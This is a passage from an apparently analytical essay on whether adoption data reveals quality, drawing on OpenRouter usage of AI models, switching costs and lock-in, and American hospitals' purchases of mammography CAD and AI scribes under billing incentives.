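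About 40% of the users who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still active in month five, as were about 40% of those who started with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June. Later groups dropped off faster, although most had not reached month five when the data ended in November. Aubakirova and colleagues regard loyal early groups as a sign of a real advance in capability. On their account, successive generations of models fail at some tasks until a new model can do them, and people who need those tasks done try that model and stay with it. If no group stays, the researchers infer that the model offered little its rivals lacked.

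The same study describes these users as locked in. Developers build their software and data pipelines around the first model that solves their problem, which makes it hard to switch even when newer models arrive. Both accounts can be true, because a model can attract customers by being the best and then retain them after better ones appear. But an evaluator who wants to know which model is best today needs to know whether users stay with a model for its quality or because they are locked in.

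Many of the people who started using GPT-4o mini when it came out in July 2024 kept using it, while every later group left quickly. All of them were using much the same model, so its quality alone can't explain the difference. Perhaps the first users had tasks that suited it better, or perhaps they had built their products around it before good alternatives existed. Either way, their continued use is decent evidence that the model was the best choice for their work when they adopted it, but weak evidence that it still was a year later.

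A model can be heavily used without retaining many of its users. Gemini 2.0 Flash was among the most used models on OpenRouter, yet no group of its users stayed in large numbers. Some users of DeepSeek's models left and then came back, and Aubakirova and colleagues attribute this to users trying the alternatives and finding them worse. If they are right, a return is better evidence of quality than an unbroken subscription, though a price cut could also bring people back. Aubakirova and colleagues work for OpenRouter or for its investor Andreessen Horowitz, and both firms benefit if people treat OpenRouter's data as a guide to quality.

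### When a worse product keeps its customers

Suppose a firm uses tool A, and a rival, B, would be worth $30 a month more to it after allowing for any difference in price. Over the firm's 12-month planning period, switching would be worth 12 × $30 = $360. Rewriting prompts, repeating tests and retraining staff would cost $400, so the firm is right to renew A.

In general, let v_A and v_B be what each tool is worth to the firm per month, net of its price. Let S be the switching cost and T the number of months over which the firm expects to benefit. The firm moves only if

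T × (v_B − v_A) > S,

so a renewal shows only that

v_A ≥ v_B − S/T.

Here S/T is $33.33, so the renewal shows the firm thinks A is at most $33.33 a month worse than B. A departure is stronger evidence, because it shows the firm thinks B is better by more than that.

Switching costs can also make a group of customers look loyal. Suppose tool B is worth $30 a month more than tool A to each of A's customers, and their switching costs are spread evenly between zero and $800. The 45% whose costs are below $360, the gain over a year, leave, and the other 55% stay. Tool A then has better retention than Claude 4 Sonnet had in month five, although all of its customers would have been better off starting with B.

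Fast progress can make this worse. If the firm expects to move again in three months, when an even better model comes out, T falls to 3 and B has to be worth over $133 a month more to justify the move. Heavy use makes switching easier to justify, because the gain from a cheaper model grows with volume while the cost of rewriting prompts mostly doesn't. Lindy, a startup, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*).

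Taboga's list of switching costs includes chat histories, coding agents that a team has configured, connections to other software, and prompts and tests tuned to one model's behaviour. OpenRouter's customers still have to retune and retest when they switch models, but they avoid much of the work of connecting to a new seller. They should therefore be less locked in than a law firm with four hundred templates in a vendor's format, and their renewals should be somewhat better evidence of quality.

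### Data that could separate quality from lock-in

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found customers still using old versions of open models after newer ones had come out. Inertia could explain this, since a version that has passed a company's own tests is a safe choice. But Li and colleagues point out that a snapshot of usage can't establish this. Researchers would have to follow the same customers through the release of a new model and record how many switched, when, and to what.

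Developers' choices for new projects would be especially informative, because a developer starting an unrelated project has little to migrate. If they choose the old model again, they probably still think it is the best, or are at least comfortable with it. If they choose a rival for the new project but keep the old model for the old one, they are keeping it more because of switching costs than quality, unless the two projects have different requirements. OpenRouter's published figures don't track individual projects.

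A rival that is both better and cheaper is another test, but only if the evaluator can establish that it is better for the customer's own work. Benchmarks alone are not enough to establish this.

### Leaders that last a few months

The ranking of models changes fast, which suggests that most customers are not firmly locked in. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 processed about 60% of its tokens. The same ten had about 30% in September and none in February, before any of them came out. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point that year.

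However, this turnover can happen in a fast-growing market without anybody switching. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) reports that OpenRouter's traffic grew from around 50 billion to over 250 billion tokens a day between January and April 2025. If every January customer had kept using the same models at the same volume, and all the new traffic had gone to other models, the old models' share would still have dropped from 100% to about 20%.

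Some customers can switch models within weeks, at least to another model from the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. These customers may have stayed with Anthropic because the new model behaved enough like the old one that their prompts still worked, or because they preferred Claude.

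Fradkin found it hard to reconcile such persistent demand with low switching costs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark without its extended reasoning mode. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%, but Claude remained more popular. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had better "vibes" for coding, or a stronger brand, or that coding tools may have worked better with it. Claude's popularity would be good evidence of its quality under the first explanation but not under the second. Under the third, it would be weaker evidence, because a model that works well inside a developer's tools is more useful to that developer but might lose its advantage if the tools were redesigned.

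### Customers who use several models

Economists call it multihoming when a customer uses competing products at the same time. Multihoming should make adoption data more informative to evaluators, because a customer who has tried two models can compare them. Demirer and colleagues found, in company-level records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, that the share of companies using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. But at most of the companies using several models, one model accounted for more than 90% of usage. Demirer and colleagues think these companies were mainly experimenting, not assigning different tasks to different models.

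If so, the 90% share is a better adoption label than a renewal alone, because the company has looked at an alternative. But the share could also mean that the company was locked into one model and only trying the others, or that it was partway through switching models. Also, nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time were OpenAI's, so many of these companies were choosing between OpenAI models.

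Fradkin found that popular coding apps such as Cline and Roo Code sent requests to a mix of models. This is weaker evidence that individuals use a mix, because an app has many users and each may stick to a single model.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed users of consumer chatbots, mostly from technology forums. Of the 170 who gave complete answers, 82% used at least two chatbots, though such enthusiasts probably try more products than most people. Those whose first chatbot was ChatGPT rated their satisfaction with it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than those who had come to it from a competitor. Awan and colleagues attribute the difference to habit, but people who can compare ChatGPT with another chatbot may also be harder to please.

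### Two estimates of the response to price

If customers are locked in, a rival's lower price should attract few of them. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the amount bought for each 1% change in price. Aubakirova and colleagues found that, across models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of about −0.06. They concluded that demand hardly depends on price. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of −1.11, which means that a 10% price cut increases use by about 12%.

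The estimates differ because expensive models tend to be better. Suppose demand for a model follows

log(use) = a − b × log(price) + c × quality,

and that quality rises with price, so that quality is roughly d × log(price) plus a constant. An analyst who plots use against price without measuring quality will see a slope of −b + c × d. If b is 1.1 and c × d is 1.04, the slope is −0.06. Buyers in this example respond strongly to price, but the better quality of the expensive models hides it.

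Demirer and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing companies that host the same open model at different prices. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so any company with enough computing power can sell access to it. The estimated elasticity nearly doubled, from −0.55 when they pooled different models to −1.08 when they compared only sellers of the same one. It was −1.11 in their preferred version, which also allows for lasting differences between sellers.

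That figure is also a limited measure of lock-in, because a customer who changes seller but keeps the same model doesn't have to rewrite any prompts. OpenRouter also often picks the seller automatically, partly by price, so some of the response comes from its software. Given both facts, an elasticity of −1.11 is surprisingly small, since one would expect buyers of an identical product to move to the cheapest seller. Li and colleagues partly explain this by noting that the same model can differ between sellers in speed, in how much text it accepts, and in how it handles errors. Neither elasticity measures how many customers would leave their current model for a better one.

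### The cost of not switching

Demirer and colleagues estimate that in 2025 open models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores (87% in their main calculation). Most of the traffic they studied still went to closed models. In their introduction they put open models' share of tokens consistently below 30%, but their more detailed figures show it rising from about 25% in January to 45% in August and returning to 25% by December.

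Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, tried to estimate how much money users lose by not switching models. For each closed model on OpenRouter in each week of summer 2025, they looked for a cheaper open model that scored higher on a benchmark. For example, the open model Qwen 235B beat GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science questions (75% against 67%) and on programming problems (52% against 46%). Qwen 235B cost $0.18 per million tokens and GPT-4.1 cost $2.00, but people used GPT-4.1 far more.

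Nagle and Yue then calculated that switching wherever such an alternative existed would have saved customers 57% to 80% of all spending on OpenRouter, depending on the benchmark and the method of choosing a replacement. They applied the median, 70.6%, to an estimated $35.1 billion market for all such access to models in 2025, which gives $24.8 billion in forgone savings. OpenRouter handles only about 1% of that market, but Nagle and Yue argue that its customers are more open to alternatives than most, so the true figure may be higher.

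Nagle and Yue treat the $24.8 billion as the value customers implicitly place on factors that price and benchmark scores don't capture, which could include reliability, a trusted brand, reluctance to use Chinese models, and switching costs. The figure is a loss to customers only if the benchmarks capture everything they care about, which Nagle and Yue don't assume. As Taboga points out, a bank may need a supplier that accepts legal liability and documents how it handles data, which the bank doesn't get by downloading a model's weights.

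This gap could mean that customers are wasting billions, or that benchmarks miss qualities worth billions. The calculation can't show which is true, because it uses benchmark scores to decide which model is better. Since test scores were poor predictors of what software maintainers would accept, the second explanation deserves at least as much weight as the first.

### The shift of 2026

OpenRouter's traffic then moved sharply away from the big American companies' closed models. Taboga's estimates cover the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

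| Week beginning | All tokens (trillions) | Closed models of the four companies (trillions) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

Traffic to the four companies' closed models nearly tripled in the first half of 2026, even as their share of total traffic fell. Total traffic grew by 50.5 trillion tokens a week, of which these models gained 8.6 trillion, or 17%. Existing customers seem to have kept much of their work on these models while most new work went elsewhere. Switching costs that protect existing projects could explain this pattern, but it could also arise if the new work consisted of simple, high-volume tasks that never needed an expensive model.

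The investor Tunguz puts the open models' share at 69.1% around the middle of 2026, among traffic that he could classify as open or closed. Later counts mostly sort models by country, which is a rough substitute because American companies also release open models and Chinese companies keep some of theirs closed. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), Chinese models processed 111 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, or 53%. The true share may be higher, since such counts seem to cover only the most used models. For a week in October, the Chinese and American totals in Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026) leave more than a third of all tokens unaccounted for. American customers are also part of the shift. 华尔街见闻's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, a Chinese news item on OpenRouter's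 data, reports that American companies on the platform sent about 58% of their tokens to Chinese models in July.

Models rank differently by spending than by tokens. The broker CLSA estimated that Chinese models had about 65% of OpenRouter's tokens in September 2026 but only 30% of the money, according to 新浪网's *里昂：中国AI模型占token用量份额升至约65%* (2026). Tokens from Chinese models therefore cost, on average, roughly a quarter as much as tokens from other models. Suppose a company sends 100 million tokens of routine sorting to a cheap model and 5 million tokens of difficult programming to an expensive one. The company uses the cheap model for more tokens but may spend more on the expensive one, and both choices may be right. An evaluator should compare models within one kind of task before treating either figure as a measure of quality.

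Token counts have other weaknesses. Employees sometimes inflate their own usage, and Dataconomy reports that free offers raised the count for MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model. Wordy models also get higher counts for the same work. Taboga notes that Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, produced about 130 million tokens on a set of tests for which the median model needed 63 million. If customers gave both models the same amount of work, Kimi K3 would appear about twice as popular.

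Still, the shift weakens the idea that customers in 2025 were permanently stuck. They may have been sensibly cautious about open models that later improved, or switching may have become worth the expense and effort only later.

### When other people's choices make a product better

Customers face switching costs because of their own past choices. Other customers' choices can also discourage switching through network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. When an AI model is popular, for instance, more people build integrations for it, share prompts and gain experience using it.

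The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled the consequences in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Customers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B. Suppose each values their favourite at 10 points more than the other, and every earlier customer of a technology adds one point to its value. At first, everyone picks their favourite. But if A gets 11 customers ahead, the next person who prefers B would gain 10 points from B's qualities and lose 11 from its smaller following. They choose A, and so does everybody after them. Sooner or later one technology gets that far ahead, and which one it is depends on the random order in which customers arrive.

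In an informational cascade, earlier choices change only what people believe about a product, whereas in Arthur's model they change how valuable it is. Each customer who joins the majority in Arthur's model is therefore better off, but an outsider who sees that product A has the whole market still can't infer that A would have been judged better on its own qualities.

Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) gives the best-known example. Typewriter makers of the 1870s chose the QWERTY layout partly to stop the type bars from jamming. Typists then learned QWERTY because offices had it, which gave offices a reason to keep buying it. August Dvorak patented a supposedly faster layout in 1936. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days, but hardly anyone switched.

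Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this history in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), arguing that the Navy experiments were badly designed and that Dvorak himself had probably been involved in them. A 1956 government study found no case for retraining QWERTY typists on Dvorak, since they improved at least as much with extra practice on their old keyboards. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that persistent lock-in to a clearly worse product should be rare. If a rival were so much better that everyone would gain from switching, somebody could make money by organising the move, for instance with discounts, free training or a guarantee.

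The reply weakens QWERTY as an example, but it gives less reason to trust adoption labels. In the renewal example, B's maker could offer the firm $50 towards its switching costs, and the firm would move. If B's maker can't afford this, the firm stays, and nobody has made a mistake. But B is still the better product, and an evaluator who treats the renewal as evidence of quality will rank the two products in the wrong order. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that the market's outcome is efficient, which doesn't imply that the most used product is the best one.

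Network effects among AI models look fairly weak so far. No model has kept the lead on OpenRouter for long, and a shared interface lets a new model work with existing software from its first day. Network effects may be stronger for complete products, such as coding assistants or office software, where a company's staff and suppliers need to work with the same files.

### Who is missing from the logs

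OpenRouter's records leave out people who use ChatGPT or other chatbots directly, and companies that buy from a model's developer or run open models on their own machines. Fradkin notes that the popular code editor Cursor doesn't appear to use the platform either. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young companies that build apps, and one account can represent thousands of people who never chose the model.

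Programming made up about half of recent traffic in Demirer and colleagues' data, and role-play about 15%. The platform labels some requests as legal, and these went to models that cost an average of $0.16 per million input tokens, compared with $1.40 for requests about improving websites' search rankings. Large law firms could easily afford a more expensive model, so they probably sent few of the legal requests.

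Accountable professionals are therefore scarce in OpenRouter's data, the largest public record of which AI models people choose. The missing professionals also tend to find it hardest to switch. A hospital that has connected a model to its patient records and taken it through a privacy review can't switch just by changing the model's name in a request. It will usually have a contract with the vendor, and OpenRouter's data won't show whether it renews or leaves.

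## Hospital purchases shaped by billing rules

American insurers often know which tools hospitals use because hospitals bill separately for some of them, including software that helps radiologists read mammograms. Researchers have compared this software's use with cancer registries and found that professionals adopted it very widely without any measurable benefit to patients.

### How Medicare made mammography software popular

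Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The radiologist then decides whether the woman needs more tests. US regulators approved the first CAD product for mammography in 1998, but in 2001 radiologists still used CAD for fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms. According to *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*, low fees for reading mammograms had led to a shortage of radiologists to read them, and Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, responded by paying more when radiologists used CAD. The higher payment began in 2002. *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning* reports that by 2008 radiologists used CAD for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

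The fee was probably the main cause of this rise. But clinics were also replacing film with digital images in the same years, which made the software easier to use, and a new product would have gained some customers by 2008 anyway.

A clinic could make money from CAD whether or not it found any cancers. In 2015 Medicare paid about $7 per mammogram for CAD, and many private insurers paid over $20. Suppose a clinic reads 10,000 mammograms a year, half at $7 and half at $20, and CAD costs it $60,000 a year. The fees bring in 5,000 × $7 + 5,000 × $20 = $135,000. Let B be what the clinic's managers would pay for the medical benefit alone, R the income from fees and C the cost. The managers buy if B + R > C, so a purchase shows only that

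B > C − R.

Without the fee, buying CAD would show that a clinic valued the medical benefit at more than $60,000 a year. With the fee, the clinic earns $75,000 a year more from CAD than it spends, so it would buy the software even if it thought patients got no benefit. If this is true of every clinic, useful and useless software sell equally well, and the likelihood ratio of a purchase is 1. The few purchases made before 2002 are therefore better evidence of CAD's value than the many made later.

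Medicare spent $33.7 million on CAD fees for breast screening in 2008, according to *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*. By 2015 the estimated cost to all American payers was over $400 million a year.

### What the software did for patients

One of the largest studies of CAD covered 625,625 digital screening mammograms that 271 radiologists at 66 US facilities read between 2003 and 2009. The researchers used tumour registries to identify the women diagnosed with breast cancer within a year. Sensitivity is the share of diagnosed women whose mammograms the radiologists had flagged, and specificity is the share of the other women whose mammograms they had cleared.

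| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Sensitivity among the 107 radiologists who read both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

CAD did not improve accuracy on any measure. The two-point difference in overall sensitivity could easily be due to chance, but even at the favourable end of the 95% interval, CAD would have raised sensitivity by only about one percentage point. Its most optimistic supporters had expected a 20% improvement. Radiologists did find more ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to a milk duct) with CAD, at 1.2 cases per 1,000 mammograms compared with 0.9 without it. Some of these cases never become dangerous, so it isn't clear that finding more of them helped the women.

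The 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD missed about 17 in every 100 cancers with it and 10 without it. They may have paid less attention to areas that the software left unmarked, as radiologists did in an earlier experiment. They also had to dismiss many false marks. Even if CAD had worked as well as its supporters hoped, it would have placed 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer it found.

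The study was observational, so the mammograms read with CAD may have differed from the others. If radiologists used CAD more often on difficult images, CAD would look worse than it was. The researchers adjusted for the women's age, ethnicity and time since their last mammogram, among other things, but couldn't adjust for the radiologists' experience. Comparing each radiologist's readings with and without CAD avoids that problem, but half of the 107 radiologists used CAD for at least 93% of their mammograms, so the few they read without it may have been unusual. The researchers advised caution about the result of this comparison. The study is good evidence that CAD didn't have a large benefit, but only weak evidence that it did harm.

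Its lead author had received grants from GE Healthcare, which makes mammography equipment, but the study's main funder was the US National Cancer Institute. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes two earlier American studies, one that found lower overall accuracy with CAD and another that found more false alarms with no gain in sensitivity.

The best evidence in CAD's favour is a large British trial in which one radiologist with CAD did about as well as two without it. But CAD replaced the second radiologist in that trial, whereas American radiologists usually read mammograms alone and used CAD as an addition. Even as a replacement, CAD cost British screening units an extra £227 to £590 per 1,000 women, depending on the unit's size. A British unit could therefore reasonably refuse software that was worth buying for an American clinic.

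### Newer screening tools have done better

Current AI tools for mammography learn from large collections of images, whereas the old software looked for features that engineers had specified. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of MASAI, a publicly funded Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either screening with AI or the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI sorted mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

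The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore ruled out the 20% increase it was designed to exclude, but it did not show a reduction. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was the same. These figures can't be compared with those for the old software because the Swedish researchers followed women for longer and so had more time to find missed cancers.

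Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) report in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* that MASAI's AI group had 29% more cancers detected at screening and 44% less reading work. They are more cautious about AI screening in general. Pooling MASAI with two other prospective trials, they estimated that AI screening detected 13% more cancers, with an interval from 17% fewer to 55% more. Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* describes MASAI as the only randomized trial of its kind as of January 2026. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway* describes another. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that a trial launched in England in November should include nearly 700,000 women over three years.

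A hospital that buys one of the newer tools when it can't bill a special fee for using it has to believe that the tool saves enough work or finds enough cancers to be worth the price. Its purchase would therefore be better evidence than most purchases of the old software.

### Why hospitals buy AI scribes

AI scribes can raise a hospital's income even if insurers pay no separate fee for their use. American doctors bill office visits at numbered levels, up to level 5 for the most complex. The level depends on how complicated the medical decisions were or how long the visit took, and the doctor's note has to support it. If a scribe records a chronic illness that the doctor discussed but would have left out of the note, the hospital may be able to bill for a higher level.

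Axios' *AI's unintended consequences* (2026) reports that vendors first promoted AI scribes as a way to give doctors time back, and now also promote them as a way to increase revenue. *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) gives the example of Ambience Healthcare. The company said in its July 2025 funding announcement that its product "drives revenue-cycle performance".

Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, followed 1,565 physicians at UCSF Health, a Californian health system, of whom 698 adopted a scribe. Compared with other physicians, adopters gained 0.80 visits and 1.81 relative value units (RVUs) a week. RVUs are the points that Medicare assigns to each service and converts into dollars. At Medicare's 2025 rate of $32.35 per RVU, the weekly gain is worth $3,044 a year per physician. The five-system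 study by Rotenstein and colleagues gave a lower figure of about $2,000.

UCSF expresses the same gains as 5.8% more RVUs and 2.8% more visits, so physicians billed roughly 3% more per visit (1.058/1.028 ≈ 1.03). About half of the extra revenue therefore came from seeing more patients and the rest from billing more for each visit, though the split is rough because the two percentages come from separate calculations.

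The two groups had followed similar trends before adoption, but physicians chose whether to use a scribe, and the early adopters may have been the ones with the most to gain. Holmgren and colleagues work for UCSF, which receives the extra revenue. They say they can't tell whether physicians provided more care, coded more accurately or billed for more care than they had provided. Insurers did not deny a larger share of adopters' claims, which UCSF takes as a sign that the notes met the insurers' standards. But an insurer can pay a claim at a lower level instead of denying it. Cigna began doing this automatically for many level 4 and 5 visits in October 2025, six months after the study's data ended.

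The formula for CAD also applies to AI scribes. If a scribe costs $2,500 a year per physician and brings in $3,044, a hospital that cares only about money would buy it even if it did nothing for doctors or patients.

Hospitals buy AI systems for more than one reason. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* (Merlino, Blue and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Cleveland Clinic, a large American health system, introduced Ambience's scribe. The clinic wanted to reduce burnout and paperwork, and it compared several products before choosing one. It also set up a group from its billing side to decide how to measure the scribe's value. The contract set targets for how many clinicians Ambience had to bring on board. After a year, established users had the scribe on in 70% of eligible visits, but this figure excludes anyone who had used it fewer than 50 times, including people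 who tried it and gave up. Some of the paper's authors work for Ambience, which benefits if the rollout looks successful.

Clinicians elsewhere have described how billing affects the choice of a scribe. In *An Evaluation of AI-Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, several said that scribes did not help them see more patients, and many valued scribes for complete notes and wording that satisfied payment rules. In *Evaluation of Socio-Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, some said that their hospital had decided before they had time to assess the products properly. These comments are anecdotal, but they suggest that a hospital's purchase may be weak evidence of what its clinicians learned in the trial.

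### The dispute over higher bills

Hospitals and insurers largely agree that providers now choose higher billing codes for patients than they used to. Caroline Pearson, who directs the Peterson Health Technology Institute, told Advisory Board (2026) that investors, insurers and providers all say in private that AI scribes contribute to this. The dispute is over whether the higher codes are correct, and most people who have published on it have money at stake.

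Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* looked at six large health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits they billed at the two highest levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and by 7 to 12 points for established ones. By 2024, one system billed 80% of new patients' visits at those levels.

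Crediting scribes with the whole increase would be wrong because Trilliant had no comparison group, most of the period was before scribes became common, and the rules for choosing a level changed in 2021. An earlier Trilliant analysis found that physicians' offices in general increased their use of a single high-level code for established patients from 38.5% of visits in 2018 to 45.0% in 2023. That rise is almost as large as the smallest one among the six systems.

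Trilliant thinks the rise probably reflects more accurate notes, since scribes record details that busy doctors used to omit. It considers fraud unlikely because that would require a conspiracy among scribe companies or among physicians at unrelated systems. The first argument is reasonable, but the second is weak because hospitals face the same incentives and buy from the same vendors, so they could all drift towards inflated coding without coordination. In Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?*, Trilliant's research chief, Allison Oakes, says that the company's main customers are hospitals and that there is no hard evidence yet either way.

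Insurers have published the opposite interpretation. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, analysed claims for hospital stays between April 2022 and March 2025. Blue Cross insurers supplied the data and pay the bills, so they would gain from lower codes. Hospitals receive more for a stay if they record a complication. Complex stays rose from 46.8% to 59.8% of the total in the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth, and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the rest. Some of this difference arises because the researchers selected the first group for its growth.

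In their data, anemia diagnoses after childbirth rose from 4.0% to 12.3% of maternity stays in one group of hospitals, while blood transfusions, a common treatment, rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. In the other hospitals, the diagnosis rose from 7.9% to 8.2%. The first group may well have been under-coding at the start, since its rate was about half that of the others. If 8.2% is about the right rate, roughly half of the first group's increase corrected under-coding and the other half was excess. But the two groups' patients could differ, and nobody has established the right rate.

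A Blue Cross insurer audited maternity cases at a hospital system that had increased its use of the diagnosis from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity admissions. Fewer than 20% of the audited cases met established clinical criteria. If those cases were typical, fewer than 4.7% of admissions involved the condition, and most of the added diagnoses were wrong. But the insurer did the audit itself and had chosen one of the most extreme systems in the country.

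The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher...* estimates that $2.3 billion in added spending may be tied to AI-enabled coding, with $663 million for hospital stays and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care. The brief by Wennberg and colleagues doesn't explain how to calculate these figures, and it doesn't analyse outpatient care, which makes up over 70% of the total. They also did not know which hospitals used AI for which claims. They inferred its role from the timing and from press releases, so the estimate is poor evidence of how much spending AI itself added.

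Hospitals reply that fuller notes correct years of under-coding. In HFMA's *Payer study* (2026), Shawn Stack of HFMA, an association for healthcare finance staff, points out that doctors often treat anemia after childbirth with iron or simply monitor it, so the lack of a transfusion doesn't make the diagnosis false. This is a fair criticism of the transfusion comparison, especially since newly recorded cases are likely to be mild, but it doesn't address the audit's findings. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that patients are older and sicker and that coding rules have changed. Those trends could explain a slow rise everywhere, but they can hardly explain why one diagnosis tripled within three years at some hospitals and barely changed at others. The association represents hospitals, and it accuses insurers of also inflating diagnoses when that increases their own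 Medicare payments.

Insurers expect costs to keep rising. AJMC (2026) reports that actuaries at 27 health plans, surveyed by the consulting firm PwC, ranked AI-enabled revenue optimization as the leading driver of cost growth for 2027. But this is a forecast by people who work for insurers. Pearson also told Axios that good data did not yet exist for 2025, the year scribes spread widely.

### Whose benefit a purchase reveals

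In American healthcare, the organisation that chooses a tool can often pass the cost on, whereas a law firm's managing partner buys a drafting tool with the firm's own money.

| | Mammography CAD | AI scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Managers of clinics and hospitals | Health system leaders, with advice from clinicians and billing staff |
| Who uses it | Radiologists | Doctors and other clinicians |
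| Who pays the vendor | The clinic or hospital | The health system |
| Who covers the cost in the end | Taxpayers and people who pay insurance premiums | Taxpayers, employers, workers and patients, through higher bills |
| Who else it affects | Women whose cancers radiologists find or miss | Patients whose doctors rely on the notes |
| What a purchase mainly reveals | The clinic expected to gain from the fee | The system expected revenue and relief for its staff to be worth the price |

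A clinic's purchase of CAD under the 2002 fee shows that the software benefited the clinic. Radiologists may also have liked the software, perhaps because it helped them find faint specks of calcium faster. The women screened had the most to lose from a missed cancer, but they did not choose the software and could not have known whether it helped.

A health system's decision to buy an AI scribe reflects several benefits combined. One is relief for doctors, which saves the health system money because fewer of them leave. If the health system expects no extra revenue from the scribe, the purchase is good evidence that it values this relief. If the extra revenue alone covers the price, the purchase is no evidence of relief, even though the doctors may be delighted. As in the multitask model, leaders responsible for a budget will give most weight to what the budget measures.

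The payment system also determines who gains. According to Dai and colleagues, when insurers pay for each visit, fuller notes bring money directly to the doctor's employer. In Medicare Advantage, where private insurers receive a fixed sum per member that rises with the member's recorded illnesses, the insurer gains first and taxpayers pay. The employer gains only if its contract gives it a share. The same scribe could therefore be worth buying for one hospital but not for another, even if their doctors and patients benefit equally.

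Late purchases may be even weaker evidence. Suppose scribes raise every adopter's bills by 3%, and insurers respond by cutting their rates by about 3%. A hospital with a scribe then earns about what it did before but also pays for the subscription, while a hospital without one loses about 3% of its revenue. Each remaining hospital now has a reason to buy a scribe, even if all the hospitals would have more money had none of them bought one. Dai and colleagues warn that late adopters could miss the early gains and still face the lower rates. Hospitals that buy for this reason are trying to avoid a loss, so their purchases aren't independent endorsements of scribes.

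### Evidence that would settle the coding dispute

Billing totals can't show whether the new codes are accurate, because the same increase can come from correcting errors or introducing them. Suppose a hospital billed 40% of visits at a high level before it had scribes and 50% afterwards. The scribes corrected an error if half of the visits had been complex all along, but introduced one if the true share was 40%.

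Trilliant suggests audits that use the scribe's own data, as do Dai and colleagues. For instance, auditors could compare the recording of a visit with the note that the doctor signed. But visits from before the scribe have no recordings, so auditors can't check how much doctors used to under-code. A randomized trial could solve this by recording visits in both groups while giving only one group the scribe's drafts. Independent coders who didn't know which group a visit came from would choose the correct billing level from the recording. If doctors without drafts billed below that level and doctors with drafts matched it, the scribe would have made coding more accurate. If doctors without drafts were already right and the others billed above it, the scribe would have inflated the bills.

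A recording shows only what people said, and a doctor could mention an old, inactive illness so that the scribe adds it to the note. So auditors should also look for signs of illness that don't depend on the conversation. For anemia after childbirth, they could check blood counts, iron treatment and follow-up tests as well as transfusions. If the newly recorded patients had normal blood counts, Stack's point about milder treatment would not justify the diagnosis.

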